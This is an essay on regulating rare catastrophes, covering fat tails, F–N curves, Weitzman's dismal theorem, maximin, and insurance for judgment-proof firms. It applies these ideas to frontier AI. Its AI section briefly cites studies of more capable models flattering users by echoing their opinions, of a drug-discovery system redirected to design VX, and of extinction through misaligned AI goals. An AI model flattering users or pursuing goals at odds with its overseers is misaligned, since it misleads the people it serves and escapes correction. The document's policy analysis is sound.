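# Tail risks in technology regulation: weighing rare catastrophes and relaxing strict rules as evidence grows

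## What tail risk means and how safety rules control it

Tail risk is the risk of very unlikely outcomes that are far worse than usual, such as a reactor meltdown or the escape of an engineered microbe from a laboratory. The name comes from probability graphs, where extreme outcomes lie in the thin ends, or tails, of the curve. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear power and gene technology have given such outcomes special attention for decades, and have often begun with strict rules while they still knew little about a technology. People writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, now face the same choices.

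Suppose a model of power saw kills about one person a year. Suppose also that a dam above a town has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting in any given year, and that a burst would drown 10,000 people. Multiplying the probability by the deaths gives an average of one death a year for the dam, about the same as for the saw. In many technical fields, "risk" means this product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the usage in risk analysis to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power, and adds that some analysts accept no other definition.

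Measured that way, the saw and the dam are equally bad. People disagree about whether a regulator should treat them as equal, but their accident records will look very different. After fifty years the saw will have killed about fifty people, and an inspector can learn from the accident reports how it kills and whether a new blade guard helped. There is a 99.5% chance that the dam will have killed no one. Even if a burst were ten times as likely, there would still be a 95% chance of no deaths over the same period.

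### Thin and fat tails

The dam's failure cannot drown more people than live below it, but the limit on deaths from a pandemic is much higher. When the limit is that high, the total harm to expect depends heavily on how quickly the probability falls as the size of the harm grows. A harm is fat-tailed when the probability falls so slowly that a few extreme events can account for most of the total harm.

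*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) illustrates the difference between thin and fat tails with people picked at random. If the heights of two people add up to 4.1 meters, which is very unlikely, the most likely combination is 2.05 meters each. If the wealth of two people adds up to $36 million, it is far more likely that one has about $35,999,000 and the other $1,000 than that each has $18 million. An extreme total comes from several fairly extreme parts when the distribution is thin-tailed, like height, and almost entirely from one part when it is fat-tailed, like wealth. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb et al., 2014) puts the formal boundary at the point where a very large total has the same magnitude as its largest single part.

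The arithmetic behind this is short. In a normal distribution (the bell curve, which suits heights), the chance of exceeding the average by more than three standard deviations is 0.00135. The chance of exceeding it by more than six is about one in a billion. Doubling the deviation has cut the probability by a factor of more than a million. Many fat-tailed quantities follow a power law instead, in which, for large enough x,

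P(X > x) = C / x^α

where X is the size of the harm, C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. Doubling x now divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already is. Taleb gives α = 1.13 for the familiar "80–20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth, and at that value doubling the size divides the probability by only 2.2. If deaths in some class of accident followed the same curve, then among accidents that killed more than 1,000 people, 46% would have killed more than 2,000.

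Past averages mislead regulators when tails are fat. The average of a sample approaches the true average as observations accumulate (if a true average exists, which it does not for α of 1 or less), but fat tails make this very slow, because so much of the true average comes from events too rare to have happened yet. Fat-tailed systems can also look calm. About 68% of normally distributed outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean. Fatter tails, such as those in financial markets, raise that share to between 75% and 95% by Taleb's account, so ordinary years vary less even though the rare bad year is worse. Taleb therefore objects to comparing deaths from pandemics with drownings in swimming pools, because a typical year is a good guide only to the drownings.

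Taleb draws sweeping conclusions from this arithmetic about the uselessness of standard statistics, but one can accept the arithmetic without accepting those conclusions. Whether a particular technology's accidents are fat-tailed is an empirical question, and there is little data to answer it if the technology has had few accidents.

### Risk and uncertainty

So far the dam has had a known chance of bursting, but in practice somebody had to estimate it, perhaps from a century of river records and some assumptions about concrete. The usual terms for this difficulty come from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities and "uncertainty" for those where they cannot. Rolling dice involves risk in his sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hardly anything outside a textbook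 does, because any real estimate might be wrong. For practical purposes, it distinguishes a component with long, well-documented service, whose failure rate engineers can treat as known, from a new type of component, for which they have only expert estimates that need continual updating. "Tail risk" covers both situations.

Uncertainty makes the calculation far less reliable for the dam than for the saw. If engineers can say only that the yearly chance of a burst is between one in a thousand and one in a million, the expected loss is between ten lives a year and one life a century. The high figure might justify emptying the reservoir, while the low one would justify hardly any action.

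### The regulator's tools

A regulator has several tools for keeping the town safe, and most real regulatory systems combine them. A prescriptive rule specifies what the owner must build or do, such as making the spillway (the channel that carries floodwater past the dam) at least forty meters wide. A performance-based rule specifies a result, such as the dam surviving a flood of a given size, and lets the owner choose how to achieve it. An inspector can check the spillway's width with a tape measure, but the prescriptive rule excludes a better spillway of a different shape. The performance-based rule allows the better design, but somebody must show that it will work in a flood that nobody has seen.

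A regulator can also require approval before use, so no one may fill the reservoir until the regulator has accepted the evidence of safety. Drug agencies work this way. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, describes and opposes calls for a similar AI license, under which companies could develop only systems already proven safe. Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the developer and delays safe products as well as dangerous ones.

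Operating limits restrict how people use something that already exists. A dam's owner, for example, may have to keep the water three meters below the crest, which lowers both the chance that the dam will burst and the amount of water that would flood the valley if it did. These limits also suit a regulator who expects to learn more about the risk, because raising the permitted water level by half a meter is much easier than rebuilding a spillway.

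Monitoring means watching the system in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of automobile air bags, which engineers tested on dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women, before the bags came into wide use around 1990. The bags still injured a considerable number of people, and engineers found out why by studying real crashes. This worked because the injuries were frequent and mostly minor. With the dam, monitoring has to catch what engineers call a precursor, a lesser failure that could have led to the catastrophe, such as a crack or a rise in seepage. Marchant and Stevens (2017) recommend decision procedures that favor early detection for technologies whose risks nobody can predict. The frontier AI laws of California and New York work partly by disclosure. According to Winter and Bullock, they require developers to publish their policies on catastrophic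 risk.

Liability applies last, after the harm has occurred. If the dam bursts, courts make the owner pay, and the prospect of paying should make the owner careful beforehand. This can work well for small harms, since the saw's manufacturer faces a claim nearly every year. But an owner cannot pay more than the company is worth, so losses beyond that point have little effect on its decisions. Insurance does not easily solve this problem. Taleb argues that nobody should ever write an uncapped policy where a catastrophe is possible. Kolt (2024) sees a related problem in AI, where developers do not pay for diffuse harm to society and so have little incentive to install adequate safeguards. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest losses, which is a good part of the case for using the other tools.

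### What makes a rule conservative

A conservative rule is stricter than the best estimate of the risk requires, to allow for unknowns. The most common form is the safety factor. Engineers often make a bridge strong enough for two or three times the greatest load they predict, and food toxicologists traditionally limited people's intake to one hundredth of the highest dose, per kilogram of body weight, that caused no observable harm in laboratory animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such margins also guard against dangers to which no one can assign a meaningful probability, including kinds of accident no one has thought of.

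Backup systems serve the same purpose, but a well-known mistake is to assume that their failures are independent. If three safety valves each fail once in a thousand times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion times. But if the valves are in the same hall, one fire may destroy them all. If the chance of such a fire is one in 100,000, the chance of losing all three valves is about 10,000 times the one-in-a-billion estimate. When one cause defeats several safeguards at once, it is called a common-cause failure.

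The argument for being conservative is that missing a real danger can do far more harm than acting on a false alarm. An airline that grounds a sound aircraft because of a suspected engine fault loses some hours. If it flies with a real fault, everyone on board may die. So it makes sense to act on evidence that would be too weak for a scientific journal. But strict rules also harm people, and that harm is harder to see. Winter and Bullock cite the charge that overregulation kept nuclear power expensive and so left people breathing the smoke of other fuels, which likely killed hundreds of thousands. That number is open to doubt because it depends on how much nuclear power lighter rules would have produced, but a margin of safety may still cause more deaths than it prevents.

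### Ignorance early, entrenchment late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma about when to regulate a technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: early on, a technology can still be controlled, but people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, and by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow." The effects are hidden at first because they depend on what people go on to build with the technology and how they rearrange their lives around it. Those same changes make control harder, because a strict rule would then disrupt existing factories, jobs and habits.

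To keep technology controllable, Collingridge recommended choices that remain easy to correct, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, tests the dilemma against some forty years of experience and finds it real but often less severe than it sounds. Some new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. If a new factory process emits a familiar pollutant, chemists already know where the pollutant goes and what it does. Knowledge was poorer for nuclear power and civil aviation, but control was unusually strong because a fairly small number of competent organizations ran the systems, hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle, and engineers could build in layers of protection. Parson expects more trouble where the harm works through a newly discovered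 mechanism, where it depends on how people choose to use a versatile tool, or where the technology is hard to define, as with artificial intelligence. He also concedes that a low death toll over a few decades does not prove that anyone has managed the risk of a rare catastrophe well.

Gary Marchant, a law professor, described the related pacing problem to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology outpacing governance and regulation. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma in that a legislature may know what it wants to do and still take years to do it. In practice, the two problems make each other worse. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) argues that American agencies must gather a great deal of information before they may regulate, and that while they wait, the young industry consolidates and gains the political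 strength to defeat them.

The law often does catch up with a technology. Parson gives the example of cars. Millions of dirty ones were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, and the controls then improved along with the technology. He adds that this counts as success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime, and with a tail risk the regulator cannot count on that. But regulating in a hurry is also risky. Winter and Bullock cite the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping but became mostly obsolete almost at once because of the personal computer. They also warn that rules tend to stick, so a bad early choice can be hard to undo.

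### Three claims about strict rules

Regulators can write rules that are designed to be revised. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this as the default for new technologies, with scheduled reviews to update each rule as information arrives. Planned adaptation means designing a rule from the start both to produce new evidence and to change in response to it. Parson likewise wants regulators to act early under uncertainty, provided they can later tighten or loosen their measures. He would also give more of the decisions to technically competent bodies, though he admits this would move some power away from democratic institutions.

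Proposals like these rest on three claims that need testing. The first is that rare catastrophes deserve extra weight, so a regulator should worry more about the dam than the saw even though their average losses are equal. The second is that strict rules can be loosened safely as a technology matures, as happened with the limit on how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport. The third is that the engineers who know a system should help write its rules, which has a precedent in the American steamboat laws of the nineteenth century.

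The claim about loosening conflicts with much of the history of regulation, because many technologies began with few rules and acquired strict ones only after people had died. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) is a book about how oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises reshaped regulation. Policymakers who write rules after a disaster can learn from a real failure, but they are working under public pressure and with one vivid accident in mind. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener warns in *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (2017) that reacting hastily to a crisis, without carefully studying what went wrong, can produce unwise rules.

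## Deciding how much weight a rare catastrophe deserves

Regulators already give rare catastrophes more weight than the average death toll would suggest. Some of the reasons are political and would apply even if the extra weight were a mistake. These political reasons explain much of what regulators do, but they don't establish whether rare catastrophes deserve the extra weight.

### Blame, dread and laws passed after accidents

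Officials who approve a dangerous product may face hearings, lawsuits and photographs of the victims, but they usually face none of these for delaying a good one, because the people it would have saved never find out. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, complained that congressional committees had criticized its approvals of new drugs too many times to count, but that he could not find one case in which they had investigated a failure to approve one. According to an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, the agency's delay over misoprostol, an ulcer drug, led to as many as 15,000 deaths in the 1980s. The article is advocacy, and its estimate depends heavily on who would have taken the drug, but officials would have the same incentive to delay even if the true number were 500.

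Public dread pushes officials the same way. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed about a decade of surveys in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first. The experts' ratings followed yearly deaths fairly closely. The public's followed what Slovic labeled dread, the fear of hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, unfairly distributed and able to kill many at once. Some of this difference is error about probabilities, but objecting to a risk that somebody else imposes on you is a moral view, and an elected government has reason to respect it.

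After an accident, legislators often pass laws shaped by blame and dread. The US Congress passed its main drug safety law in 1938, after a poisonous solvent in a medicine had killed about a hundred people, and strengthened it in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress required double hulls on new tankers about a year and a half after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Officials must then enforce such laws for decades, even if they would have given the risk a different weight.

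All of this gives more weight to catastrophes that resemble the last one. No victims can testify about a catastrophe that has never happened. Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophic event is, and that politicians delay precautions when they cost money now and the benefits come in the distant future. The same government can therefore easily do too much to prevent a repeat of an old disaster and too little to prevent a new kind.

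### Writing the extra weight as a number

Safety engineers have a compact way to write down how much extra weight they give to large accidents. They draw an F–N curve, a graph that shows, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N people or more. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph:

F(N) = C / N^a

*C* sets the overall strictness, and *a* sets how fast the permitted frequency falls as accidents get larger. The formula looks like the power law for fat tails, but the regulator chooses this exponent, while the one in the power law describes how accidents behave.

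One machine kills one person every year, and another kills 1,000 people once every 1,000 years, so each kills one person a year on average. Suppose the limit on the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people is C/Nᵃ. If a = 1, the limit is C for the first machine and C/1,000 for the second. Their yearly frequencies are 1 and 1/1,000, so both exceed their limits by the same factor, 1/C. If a = 2, the first machine's limit stays at C, but the second's drops to C/1,000,000, and its frequency is now 1,000/C times its limit. The second machine then exceeds its limit by a factor 1,000 times as large as the first machine does, even though their expected deaths are equal.

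More generally, an accident type exceeds its limit by a factor of F × N^a / C. This is the expected deaths, F × N, multiplied by N^(a−1) and divided by C, so each death counts N^(a−1) times. With a = 1, every death counts once, however many people die together. With a = 2, each of the dam's 10,000 deaths counts 10,000 times as much as a death from the saw.

Governments have used both slopes. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the British Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. Analysts commonly extend this single point to other death tolls with a = 1, which gives a limit of 0.01/N. Dutch planners long used a guide value of 0.001/N² for industrial sites, starting at ten deaths.

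| Accident kills at least | British line (a = 1) | Dutch line (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 people | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 people | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 billion years |

The two lines are better compared by their slopes because they have different legal meanings. The British line marks where risk becomes intolerable, whereas Dutch authorities could exceed theirs if they gave reasons. When the number of deaths rises from ten to 1,000, the British limit becomes 100 times stricter and the Dutch limit 10,000 times stricter.

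A limit with a = 2 is very hard to meet when accidents are fat-tailed. Suppose the frequency of accidents at a plant falls as the death toll rises, with the exponent of 1.13 that Taleb gives for wealth, and the plant just meets the Dutch line at ten deaths. At 1,000 deaths, the frequency will be about 55 times the limit. Ordinary improvements in maintenance can't close that gap, so the owner has to reduce the number of people an accident could reach, often by keeping houses away from the plant.

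The steep slope also implies a trade-off that few people would defend if asked about it directly. If a = 2, preventing one accident that kills 1,000 people is worth as much as preventing a million separate deaths. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no simple function of N is adequate, because the harm an accident does to society depends on what it reveals. A train crash may kill many people without revealing anything new about trains, while a small reactor accident may suggest that the whole design is unsafe.

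An argument for extra weight therefore has to justify a value of *a* above 1. Some of the best-known arguments support only closer attention to catastrophes, which is compatible with counting every death once.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The boldest argument for giving rare catastrophes extra weight comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) presented what he called the dismal theorem. He claimed that under some conditions the possibility of catastrophe can dominate a cost-benefit analysis, however much data economists collect.

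The first step concerns learning from limited data. The one-in-a-billion chance of landing at least six standard deviations above average in a normal distribution assumes that we know the average and the spread. If we have to estimate both from eleven observations, the true spread may be larger than the sample suggests. Allowing for that raises the chance that the next observation lies at least six estimated standard deviations above average to roughly one in 10,000. Uncertainty about the spread is enough to replace the thin-tailed normal distribution with a fat-tailed one, called Student's t. More observations thin the tail, but it always stays fatter than the normal distribution's.

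The second step is about how much losses hurt. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, and they measure how much more with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 2, which Weitzman used, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. As consumption approaches zero, the worth of an extra dollar rises without limit.

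Weitzman then multiplied the probability of a disaster by the value of an extra dollar in that disaster. In his model, the probability falls as a power of the disaster's scale, while the value rises exponentially. For large enough disasters, the value rises faster than the probability falls, so the average value of a dollar set aside for the future is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst case.

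William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought this absurd. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined an asteroid that would end all consumption unless humanity spent $10 trillion to deflect it. Under a utility function like Weitzman's, humanity should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10^-20, or 10^-1,000,000. The same reasoning could justify spending most of the world's income to prevent any catastrophe people can imagine.

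Weitzman had seen the difficulty and put a floor under consumption, below which society counts as dead. The floor depends on a number he wrote as λ, which measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of death. If λ = 100, for example, a person would give up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. With the floor in place and risk aversion at 2, the largest share of consumption worth paying to remove a probability q of total catastrophe works out as

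share = qλ / (1 + qλ)

For q = 0.005 and λ = 1,000, the share is 83%, the figure Weitzman reports. It falls to 33% with λ = 100, a conventional value for one person's life, and to 0.1% with λ = 1,000 and q = 0.000001. Capping the loss makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends on multiplying a probability nobody can measure by a value nobody can agree on. Weitzman's main point therefore still holds, because the answer changes with the cap and so remains unreliable.

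Nordhaus also disputed the evidence. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that large falls in national output did have a power-law tail, with an exponent of about 4.2, or about 2.4 for the very worst falls. For the expected loss to be infinite, risk aversion would have to exceed the exponent by more than one, which means exceeding 3.4 even with the lower exponent. Ordinary estimates are nearer 2. The data are decent evidence about wars and depressions but weaker evidence about a global collapse, because every country in them could trade with and borrow from a functioning outside world.

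Weitzman estimated a 1% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 20°C. He averaged the upper estimates of 22 studies and added a rough allowance for further releases of greenhouse gases as the planet warms. He called such figures "unbelievably crude." Nordhaus pointed out that averaging the upper ends of independent studies overstates the tail, because combining their data should narrow the range. He used ice cores to argue for an upper bound of about 12°C. Nordhaus has the stronger statistical argument, though 12°C of warming would still be a catastrophe.

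His most useful objection for a regulator is that the dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be, but not how any particular rule would change it. If no rule could stop the largest asteroids, their contribution to the tail is irrelevant to choosing between rules, however enormous the loss.

Nordhaus suggests a practical test, using the example of how far from an earthquake fault to build. Planners first find the best distance while ignoring earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years. They then repeat the calculation with the 1,000-year earthquake included, then the 10,000-year earthquake, and so on. If the best distance settles at 100 meters, the extreme tail hardly matters. If it goes from 100 to 200 to 400 to 1,000 meters with no sign of stopping, the tail dominates and no best distance exists. In intermediate cases the distance settles slowly, and a planner who stops adding rarer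 earthquakes too early will build too close.

Weitzman wanted to judge case by case how far data and basic science already limit the worst outcome, rather than apply the theorem to every frightening risk. He worried less about asteroids than about the climate because astronomers know their orbits and past collision rates. He also worried less about genetically modified crops because countless mutations have already occurred in nature, and plants with an artificial gene that suits farmers are unlikely to outcompete wild ones. Taleb and colleagues started from the same concern with fat tails but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about these crops, which they consider a threat to the whole ecosystem. The disagreement can't be settled mathematically because it is about biology, in particular whether a harmful gene would spread or die out.

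When losses are fat-tailed, a regulator who leaves out rare events may get the expected loss badly wrong. Setting a = 1 and counting the whole tail is enough to correct that error. Setting a above 1 also requires the claim that a death is worse when many others die with it. Weitzman's risk aversion supports that claim only for disasters large enough to kill everyone or make the survivors much poorer.

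### Losses that nobody can undo

Irreversibility might supply that further claim. People often say that society should take special care with harms it cannot reverse, but they usually don't define irreversibility carefully enough. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. The death caused by the saw is as irreversible as the deaths below the dam.

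Irreversibility can matter for two reasons. A choice may close off later choices, which makes it valuable to wait and learn. Some losses, such as the extinction of a species, also differ in kind from losses that money can make good. Both reasons can apply on either side of a decision. Weitzman notes that the buildup of greenhouse gases may prove irreversible and hugely expensive, but that massive investment in clean energy is also hard to recover if much of it proves unnecessary.

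A large enough catastrophe also destroys the means of recovery. A town that loses fifty people to the saw over fifty years can train new carpenters and redesign the blade guard, but if the dam kills everyone at once, nobody remains to rebuild the town. Ten thousand deaths spread across a country leave its schools, hospitals and families mostly able to function, while the same number in one valley may not. This is a reason to count concentrated deaths more heavily, and it grows stronger as the loss approaches a whole community. It therefore hardly supports a fixed exponent that applies the same formula to 20 deaths and 20,000.

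The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against this kind of caution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). In his view, societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever appear, and they cannot tell in advance which ones are real. Requiring proof that a technology is harmless before anyone tries it prevents the trials that would show whether it is, and leaves in place any older danger it would have removed. It also diverts money to guarding against particular predicted disasters and away from general wealth, knowledge and medical care, which help with disasters nobody predicted. Wildavsky called this general capacity resilience and thought it the better strategy when people know little.

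Wildavsky's argument for trial and error is right about a very large number of hazards and makes many strict rules look worse, but it depends on errors that are small and that people notice soon enough to act on. An engineer can fill a new reservoir half a meter at a time and check for seepage at each stage, but a dam burst above a town is too destructive to use as a way of learning.

Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, favors learning from experience for most risks, including regional disasters, where a country can combine prevention with steady improvement. He thinks learning from experience fails for risks that could end civilization, because such events are too rare to learn from and too destructive for anyone to apply the lesson afterward. This distinction is about right. Most accidents that regulators worry about, including some worse than a regional disaster,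 would not end civilization. Wildavsky's approach still works for them if people can keep early failures small.

### Planning for the worst case

Some people would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without calculating expected losses. This decision rule is called maximin. Suppose a new medicine would save 1,000 lives a year but might, through some unknown reaction, kill 10,000 people. Banning it seems to have a worst case of no change, so maximin favors the ban, and it does so whether the chance of the reaction is 50% or one in a million. If the chance is one in a million a year, the ban would prevent the medicine from saving 1,000 lives a year in order to avoid an expected loss of one life a century.

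This is why Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general. He allows exceptions, but two of them cover cases where eliminating the worst outcome would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway, because it is either fairly likely or bad enough to outweigh its low probability. In those cases, maximin only reaches the same answer faster. The exceptions that can change the decision are fat tails and Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities can't be assigned to the outcomes.

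His catastrophic harm precautionary principle is milder. It recommends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, partly because of the human and political failings described earlier. If people habitually underrate large, distant losses, a rule of thumb that favors precaution may bring them closer to the right expected value. Because much of the principle serves to correct this bias, a regulator with good estimates and no such bias would need it less.

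In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the stronger precautionary principle, under which whoever creates a possible risk must prove it safe. He argues that it forbids every option, since regulating, doing nothing, and anything in between all create risks. In the medicine example, the ban's worst case looked harmless only because the list left out the untreated patients. If the medicine might also stop an epidemic, the ban's worst case could be much worse than 10,000 deaths. Benefits have tails too, and they are easy to overlook because there is no record of the disasters an unbuilt technology would have prevented.

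Germany's nuclear phase-out shows the harm such an omission can do. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed several reactors at once and set a schedule for closing the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that fossil-fuel plants, mostly coal-fired, replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

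Whether the closures were worth the deaths from smoke depends almost entirely on the exponent a. Suppose the closures removed the risk of one kind of accident, which would have killed 10,000 people, and count each death from smoke as a separate accident. With a = 1, the closures were justified only if that accident would otherwise have happened at least about once every nine years, which nobody believes. With a = 2, they were justified if it would have happened at least about once every 90,000 years, which a reasonable person could believe of some reactor designs. A regulator who chooses a = 2 is accepting all those deaths from smoke, perhaps without noticing.

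Wiener calls this sort of choice a risk–risk trade-off. He thinks such trade-offs are neglected partly because governments divide the work among agencies, with one overseeing reactors and another air quality, and because the people a decision harms indirectly often have no voice in it. He recommends estimating the important side effects and then looking for an option that reduces several risks together. Early air bags, for instance, saved adults but killed some children, and the solution was to move children to the back seat and design bags that adjust to the passenger. The same comparison applies to precautions against extreme risks. Weitzman asks how the bad tail of climate change compares with the bad tails of its proposed remedies, such as nuclear power or deliberately cooling the planet.

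Regulators cannot trace every side effect, so Wiener suggests looking further only where the answer might change the decision and is worth the delay. That is sensible, though it gives an agency some room to decide that inconvenient side effects are not worth studying.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

Part of the case for regulating catastrophes is that a company can't lose more than it is worth, so it has too little incentive to prevent larger harms. This holds even if catastrophes are no worse per death than other accidents. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, because it can lose at most $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that eliminated the risk,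 even though the safeguard would prevent twice that much expected harm.

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines whether compulsory insurance could correct the problem, with frontier AI as his main example. An insurer facing a large payout has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for risky behavior, pay for safety research and refuse to cover careless companies. But insurance also causes moral hazard, meaning a company takes less care once somebody else will pay. Trout therefore looks for conditions in which the insurer's supervision outweighs the loss of care.

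Trout finds insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's own customers, because those people can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. For frontier AI, he recommends a narrow insurance mandate that covers catastrophes and leaves out routine claims. Ideally, a single specialist insurer owned by the developers it covers would provide the insurance, and the law would bar developers from meeting the mandate through their own insurance subsidiaries. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he reports that it did not fund the research.

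Trout acknowledges that insurers have a mixed record as supervisors. Some have enforced safety codes and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-checking that reduced clients' liability more than the danger they posed. Even a good insurer limits what it pays, and above that limit neither the insurer nor the company has a financial reason to care how large the loss is. Insurance increases the size of the losses that companies have reason to prevent, but regulators still have a role in preventing larger ones.

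This justifies more regulatory effort on catastrophes than on small accidents, because courts and markets already deal with many of the small ones. It does not justify a > 1, because if the company could pay in full, it would count exactly the expected harm, and a regulator standing in for that missing incentive should do the same.

One accident can also damage companies that had no part in it. The fire that destroyed the airship *Hindenburg* in 1937 killed 36 people and effectively ended passenger airship travel. Investigators identified no deaths from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the American nuclear industry still suffered for decades. Trout worries that an AI accident could do the same to the AI industry. Suppose an accident at a developer with 5% of the market would cost the industry $100 billion in lost business. That developer would bear about $5 billion of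 the loss, and its rivals would bear the rest. Each company therefore takes less care than would be best for the industry as a whole.

Companies in that position may welcome a common rule. But losing an industry harms the public only if people have overreacted and the industry was worth keeping. If the accident showed that the technology was more dangerous than its makers had admitted, the public is making better use of new information by turning away from it. Asking a regulator to protect an industry's reputation also carries some risk, because hiding a near miss would protect it too. The argument is sound if it rests on the harm to people from abandoning a useful technology, such as the extra coal smoke in Germany, and not on shareholders' losses.

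### The case made for AI

Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* applies several of these arguments to AI. A black swan, in Taleb's sense, is an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme effect and seems explainable only afterwards. Kolt expects such events from AI because larger models trained on more data can acquire abilities that earlier models lacked, with little warning. More capable models are also not necessarily more reliable. In one study he cites, more powerful models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them. In another, researchers adapted a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and in less than six hours it had designed the nerve agent VX and many other chemical weapons.

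Kolt also says that proposals such as the EU's AI Act concentrated on immediate harms. He sets out five principles for regulators: anticipate risks early, use a variety of approaches, make sure they can scale with the technology, experiment, and recalibrate as estimates of the risk change.

Kolt argues persuasively that developers lack the incentive to prevent these harms, but his use of the phrase "black swan" is less convincing. Several of the harms he fears most, such as the distortion of public debate, would build up over years rather than happen on a single date. An F–N curve counts separate accidents, so it cannot represent them. They may deserve regulation, but for the same ordinary reasons that pollution does. The VX example fits the idea of tail risk much better, although designing a poison on a computer is still several difficult steps from making and releasing it.

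A more basic objection is that regulators do not know enough about AI to manage its risks at all. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that risk management requires some knowledge of the possible outcomes. Generative AI systems and the societies that use them are complex and changing, so some of the resulting harms will be impossible to foresee, and no risk assessment can prevent those. Howell would accept that some harm is inevitable, write rules for particular uses, and focus on compensating people afterwards, partly through insurance.

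Under Knightian uncertainty, as Sunstein (2024) describes it in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, people can name the possible bad outcomes but cannot say how probable each one is. Howell's claim that people cannot even name the outcomes goes further. If Howell is right, maximin fails as well, because a regulator cannot compare worst cases it cannot identify.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, disputes the related claim that uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk is a reason not to regulate it. He points out that governments have long acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, and he defends maximin where a new technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe. He also thinks people can roughly estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They can break the route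 to extinction into stages, such as building an AI more capable than people and failing to make its goals match theirs, then use past cases to estimate the probability of each stage and multiply those probabilities.

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage into a single figure hides how uncertain that figure is. If there are three stages and each has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%. Tokson also cites a survey as showing that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In that survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance that high, depending on the question's wording, so "majority" is a generous reading.

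Tokson's two defenses also do not depend on each other. If the chance of human extinction is anywhere near 10%, or even 0.1%, expected value alone justifies expensive precautions, without counting any death more than once or appealing to maximin. Maximin is meant for people who reject all such estimates, and those people are the least likely to agree with Tokson that the risk is more than trivial.

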